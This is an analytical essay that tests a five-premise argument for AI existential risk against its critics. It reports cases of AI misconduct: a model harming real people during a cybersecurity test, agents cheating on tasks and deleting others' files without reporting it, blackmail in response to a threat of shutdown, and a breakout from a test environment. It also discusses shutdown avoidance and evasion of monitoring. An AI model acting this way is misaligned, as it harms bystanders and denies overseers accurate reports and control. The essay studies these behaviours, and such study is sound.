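| P1: People can build AI much more capable than they are | Westerstrand and colleagues, who think intelligence needs a living body | Weizenbaum, whose stronger argument applies even to a wise computer | Who wants such a machine, and what for? |
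| P2: High capability does not guarantee good goals | Müller and Cannon, if capability means general intelligence | Horkheimer and Adorno, whose Juliette is an example of it | Why call skill at finding means "reason"? |
| P3: Most goals give AI reason to seek power and resist correction | Thorstad, in the strong form that a catastrophe requires | Chiang and Stross, who see similar behaviour in companies | Don't companies already do this? |
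| P4: We cannot yet reliably give AI the goals we intend | Thorstad in part, since he doubts that the errors would be large enough | Gebru and Torres, who think nobody can properly test a machine meant for every task | Who are "we"? |
| P5: One failure could be irreversible | People who expect several chances to step in | Schuster and Woods, who use the same point against Brassier | Who may decide which risks everyone runs? |

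Most of those who deny a premise are analytic philosophers with no general objection to calculation. Westerstrand and colleagues use Habermas, but their case against P1 depends on a theory of mind that someone could accept without knowing any critical theory. Horkheimer and Adorno support the premises more than they undermine them.

Whether people distrust those who warn about AI risk often depends on what they already think of the premises. Bristow and colleagues observe that people's estimates of the chance of uncontrollable AI affect how much they trust the good faith of those who warn about it. Anyone who thinks the danger is close to zero will naturally look for another reason why rich people keep talking about it. This suspicion results from rejecting P1 or P3, so using it as evidence against either premise would be circular.

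*AI and the falling sky*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, opens with a Buddhist tale about a hare that is hit on the head by a falling fruit and decides the Earth is coming to an end. Soon every animal in the forest is running. The article uses the tale to caution against letting existential risk crowd out other ethical concerns. In the traditional story, though, the animals learn that the hare was wrong only because a lion stops them, goes back to the tree and finds the fruit.

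### Can people build it?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) checked how well academic authors support their claims about AI and existential risk. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two indexes of scholarly journals, for papers in English that mentioned AI together with terms such as "human extinction". They removed 45 duplicates from the 233 results, kept 110 of the remaining 188 papers after reading the abstracts, and kept 81 of those after reading them in full. At least two of the three researchers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI and risk, how it handled time and probability, and which material and social conditions it discussed.

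They found that many of the papers define AI by comparing it with people, and that a considerable proportion link loss of control of AI to its becoming conscious or self-aware. Authors tend to assume that this will happen without explaining how. Estimates of dates and probabilities are very common. Hardly any of the papers discuss the chips, electricity and investment that AI depends on, or who owns them. An earlier paper by Thorstad is among the exceptions. It argues that growth in AI's abilities will run into physical limits and falling research productivity.

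Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries", an existing phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than as possibilities that policymakers must prioritise. They also offer readers a checklist, which includes whether an author slides from AI to AGI, treats extinction as calculable, or would gain from public attention to AI.

This is a fair complaint about a body of writing. An author who thinks the danger begins when machines become conscious has misunderstood the argument, because P1 requires only capability. But such mistakes don't make P1 any less likely to be true. Bareis and colleagues give good reasons to think that many authors defend their claims badly, but they also treat the claims themselves as implausible, which needs a separate argument.

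The sample is also limited, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge, because the two indexes don't cover every view and critical authors seem to publish elsewhere. Many authors on the other side do too, since Bostrom set out his case most fully in a book and others have published theirs as reports or online essays. Bareis and colleagues usually report their findings as "many" or "few" papers, so a reader can't tell whether a fault appears in 20 papers or 60. They also mistakenly credit the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring existential risk to the centre of American policy. Andreessen dismisses talk of extinction, which is easy to miss if one groups people by their wealth and friends instead of by what they say.

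Their point about material conditions could count against P1, however. If chips or electricity ran short, AI might never become much more capable than people. One way to look for such a slowdown is the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, so material limits had not yet stopped progress.

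The same figures help test the claim that AI systems are not really agents. Westerstrand and colleagues argued that a program that calculates likely words has no intelligence of its own. But a system that completes a freelance project has to choose its steps, deal with the ones that go wrong and deliver something a client would accept. P1 and P3 require agency only in this practical sense, and whether the system understands anything makes no difference to the client or to anyone it harms.

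The index makes P1 more plausible but doesn't establish it. The best agent still fell short on more than half the projects, while P1 is about AI much more capable than people. Progress could also slow down. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes leading proponents of AI for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI". The complaint is reasonable, but P1 is only the claim that people can build such a machine, and someone who accepts it may strongly hope that they decide not to.

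### Would it seek power?

Thorstad's objection to P3 would apply even if every AI company were a charity run by saints. He begins by separating three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- *Goal realization*: power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents would in fact seek power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: a wide range of agents would seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose control permanently.

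Only catastrophic goal pursuit would support the conclusion that AI threatens humanity's existence, and it is much harder to defend than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. One therefore has to show both that power is useful to an AI system and that the system cares so little about everything else that it would disempower humanity to get it.

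Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put such claims on a mathematical footing in 2021. A small example illustrates the idea. Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of three states, called Off, A and B. If it lets somebody switch it off, it stays in Off. If it keeps running, it can choose between A and B. There are six ways to rank the three states from best to worst, and Off comes first in two of them. In the other four, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown. If a running agent can choose among *n* states instead of two, then:

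share of rankings that favour staying on = *n*/(*n* + 1)

If an agent that stays on can choose from 99 states, staying on is better in 99 per cent of the rankings. Turner and colleagues proved a more general result that also covers agents that move between states and give less weight to later rewards. They conjectured that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

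Thorstad objects that the proof is about keeping options open, and that the claim about taking resources from others remains a conjecture. He also denies that we can predict how an actual agent will behave by counting rankings. He uses himself as an example. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but he could commit many other crimes against her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. That never brought him close to becoming one, because his upbringing did not assign him values at random.

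Thorstad adds an example called Dreamland. Suppose engineers replace Off with 98 harmless states, in each of which the agent counts sheep in a slightly different way. The agent can never leave Dreamland once it enters. With A and B there are now 100 states, so Dreamland contains the agent's favourite in 98 per cent of the rankings. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would go there and count sheep for ever, and the problem of shutdown would be solved. Thorstad accepts that no sensible agent would care about the difference between one way of counting sheep and another. But he argues that this makes the number of states a poor guide to behaviour, and that it was equally poor when shutdown was a single state.

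These are good objections to using the theorem as a forecast, but they are less reassuring about AI. Thorstad's comparison with his own upbringing assumes that training instils values about as well as decent parents do, which P4 denies. He accepts that training can go wrong, and describes a program that earned points for leaving no visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he doubts that more capable systems would make errors nearly large enough for a catastrophe. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

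Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, explain why a language model might answer so well. It learns by imitating human writing, so its goals tend to resemble human ones, and it shows no sign of maximising anything. But they point out that companies now also reward models for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. This resembles the training of game-playing programs, which often find strategies no human would use. The more a model learns from such rewards, the less we may be able to predict what it will do from its human-sounding answers.

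### How current systems behave

Some evidence now exists about the difference between what a model says and what it does. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people who had no part in the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 test runs.

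Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. The model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently went ahead in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

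GPT-4o's sensible answer about tumours is therefore weaker evidence than Thorstad needs. A model can give the right moral answer when asked and still do the wrong thing in the middle of a task, which is P2 on a small scale. The incident also supports P4, since neither Anthropic nor the testers wanted this behaviour. It supports P3 much less, because the model used unacceptable means to complete a task people had set and did not try to gain lasting power over anyone.

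*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of similar cases, lists 25 in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. No agent in those cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. The catalogue rates the agents as far from able to keep a rogue operation running against a determined effort to shut it down. Resisting correction, the part of P3 that would make a mistake hard to undo, is still mostly a prediction.

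Cheating is more common and easier to measure. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Each model faced 25 scenarios, with five attempts at every version. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

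Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If cheating increased with capability, GPT-6.2 Astra should have been among the worst, since it is one of the most capable models. Critics who hold companies responsible for what their products do can reasonably cite these results, because a company whose model cheats in most of its runs can hardly blame the nature of intelligence when a rival's model almost never cheats.

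But we can't tell from the figures which choices made the difference. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0 per cent of runs, so the same developer produced very different results. Companies may have trained the better models differently, or those models may be good enough at the tasks not to need to cheat. They may also be better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests. If the improvement comes from training, P4 is becoming less true, but if it comes from recognising tests, the low scores are partly misleading.

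Even 0.8 per cent is not obviously low enough. An agent that did a million tasks would cheat 8,000 times if temptations to cheat were as common in real work as in the test scenarios, though they are probably rarer. The true rate could also be higher than tests suggest. UK AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. A company could tolerate such an error rate for most purposes, as it does with human employees, but P5 is about systems for which a single failure would be too many.

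### A social explanation of misconduct

In simulated tests, a model whose continued operation was threatened sometimes resorted to blackmail, which most commentators treated as a malfunction. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues instead that the model had learned from the written record of human dealings, which is full of coercion that people regard as normal. Many critical theorists would find this explanation congenial.

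Sornette and colleagues use the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people relate to one another in four basic ways: by sharing as a group, by rank, by taking equal turns and by price. Blackmail combines rank with price, because someone with power over another person sets a price for silence. They place it at the far end of a range that includes debt traps, unequal treaties and a monopoly's take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Training with human raters makes the friendlier patterns more likely, but the coercive ones remain and may reappear when the stakes are high and one side has most of the power.

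If this is right, the critics' concern with domination helps explain P4. A company cannot easily remove coercion from a model that learned it from a society where coercion often works. But all the leading language models learn from broadly similar human writing, so the theory doesn't explain why one cheats nearly eighty times as often as another. What companies do after this initial training evidently matters a great deal. Sornette and colleagues could reply that a shared storage folder puts little pressure on a model, and that they expect its restraint to fail under pressure. Testing the better-behaved models in high-stakes situations that they don't recognise as tests would help settle this.

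### Could people still step in?

The clearest opponents of the remaining premise, P5, have made their case in newspapers and interviews. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by Torben Swoboda and colleagues, collects what such critics say and turns it into three arguments with numbered premises. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group was not neutral, but anyone can check its reasoning.

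Swoboda and colleagues use the term "checkpoints argument" for the claim that humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Others have pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until somebody had automated the whole economy, and that people could refuse to give it weapons or could turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money by trading, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone turned it off.

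That reply is too quick because it depends on defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in nearly everything, including persuasion and planning. Given that definition, it is hard to avoid concluding that a superintelligence would get past each safeguard. But a system only somewhat better than people at most things would probably come earlier, and it might well fail to hide its copies. The reply works better as a reason not to rely on the later checkpoints than as proof that they would fail.

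They think the decision whether to build the machine is a more promising checkpoint, but they doubt that companies would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for. Since then, OpenAI has paused training after its agents broke out of a test environment, and Anthropic has delayed a model by six weeks. These decisions show that companies sometimes stop for a while, but not that they would all stop together for as long as necessary.

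The argument from human frailty is closer to what critical theorists believe. On this argument, AI becomes dangerous only through human greed, carelessness or malice, which people have good reason to tackle anyway, so there is little need to study machines that take over. Swoboda and colleagues answer that this may not cover every case, because separate teams could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If the critic counts that as frailty too, every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the claim no longer guides action.

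UK AISI's incident is a good test of this argument. People had given the model access to the open internet and switched off some of its safeguards, under what UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions". Anthropic notes that internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests. That change should prevent a repeat even if nobody corrects the model, which favours the critics. But the testers knew they needed this change only after a model had behaved unexpectedly, and they could learn from the failure because it was small.

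### Does a premise-by-premise answer accept too much?

A critical theorist may object to this approach. The five premises cover a machine, its goals and an unspecified "we" who would like to control it, but not owners, workers or investors. Anyone who answers them one at a time has agreed to discuss AI without discussing the society that produces it, and has accepted that critics must disprove a catastrophe before they may talk about anything else. For this reason, Bareis and colleagues want people to focus less on the worst thing AI could do and more on the conditions under which companies build and use it.

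The objection has some force, because accepting a question can mean accepting its premise. Workers who debated with Frederick Taylor how to load iron fastest had already conceded that they should load it as fast as possible. Bareis and colleagues borrow another example from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who complained about the "radical foreshortening of the conditional". An author starts with "if machines became superintelligent", and a few pages later is discussing what governments must do now that they will. Readers who follow the details of the scenario can easily forget that nobody has argued that machines will become superintelligent.

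Listing premises helps guard against that trick, however, because the author has to defend P1 separately. The premises also don't commit anyone to the existing order. Suppose an engineer warns that the dam above a town has cracked. The townspeople may answer that the company built it there to save money, ignored their protests and pays the engineer's wages. Even if all of this is true, they still need to know whether the dam has cracked. But the history matters when they decide what to do. An engineer who takes the dam for granted will recommend a repair, while the townspeople may prefer to drain the lake.

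By asking different questions about AI risk, the critics can find a better remedy, but they cannot show that no remedy is needed. According to Bristow and colleagues, one real difference between the two sides is that people in AI safety doubt how much developers can do about the problems that worry them, while their critics expect more of developers. Someone who thinks no developer can avoid building superintelligence will look for ways to make it safe, but someone who thinks developers have a choice may conclude from the same five premises that companies should build narrower systems, as Gebru and Torres recommend.

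### Have writers on AI risk answered the social critique?

Both sides can be accused of talking past the other. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 papers and found only one that dealt directly with the power of technology companies, a commentary by Leggett, who describes a "corporate market machine" that already manipulates people better than any human could. They chose papers mainly concerned with existential risk, so one would not expect a full theory of capitalism in each. But an author who predicts what companies will build should say something about why they build it.

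Swoboda and colleagues respond to critics but leave out the central complaint. They treat existential risk as the risk of extinction, so their discussion excludes a future in which everyone survives under permanent domination. They answer the charge that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate public policy by saying that executives have long dominated policy in many industries, including tobacco and energy, and that their power comes from their existing resources. They are probably right about the causes, but this is an odd answer to a critical theorist because it concedes that executives have too much power and adds only that they had it before the talk of extinction.

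The evidence on lawmaking is better. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. At least in that case, fear of catastrophe did not displace laws about present harm.

Other writers on AI risk have gone further. Kulveit and colleagues centred their argument on institutions that no longer need people, and Scott Alexander read about the Frankfurt School and asked what it would put in place of ordinary reform. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a post on LessWrong, raises the objection that one of its arguments also seems to apply to corporations, in which case "we need an explanation of why those are not an existential risk". Stross and Chiang, writing as critics, had already asked much the same question.

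Salib and Goldstein expect people and AI systems to compete for scarce resources even if the systems are fairly humanlike, because humans fight wars with each other. To make cooperation worthwhile, they propose letting sufficiently capable AI systems own property, make contracts and bring some kinds of lawsuit. This remedy addresses social structure, but it relies on property and contract, the institutions that Marx distrusted most. Many people might soon have as little real choice as the wage labourers Marx described if they had to bargain with machines that worked faster and cost less. Salib and Goldstein call their proposal only a beginning, and a critical theorist could help them develop it by asking who could refuse the terms.

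The social critique also has a place inside the argument for AI risk. Thorstad uses a six-premise version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. One premise, missing from the five-premise version, is that there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that act on their own. Thorstad mentions ways to resist each of the other five, from technical obstacles to the view that a future without humanity might not be so bad, but suggests none for the premise about incentives. Yet incentives depend on laws, owners and investors, and people can change them. A critic who explained how to change these incentives would be both denying a premise and criticising society.
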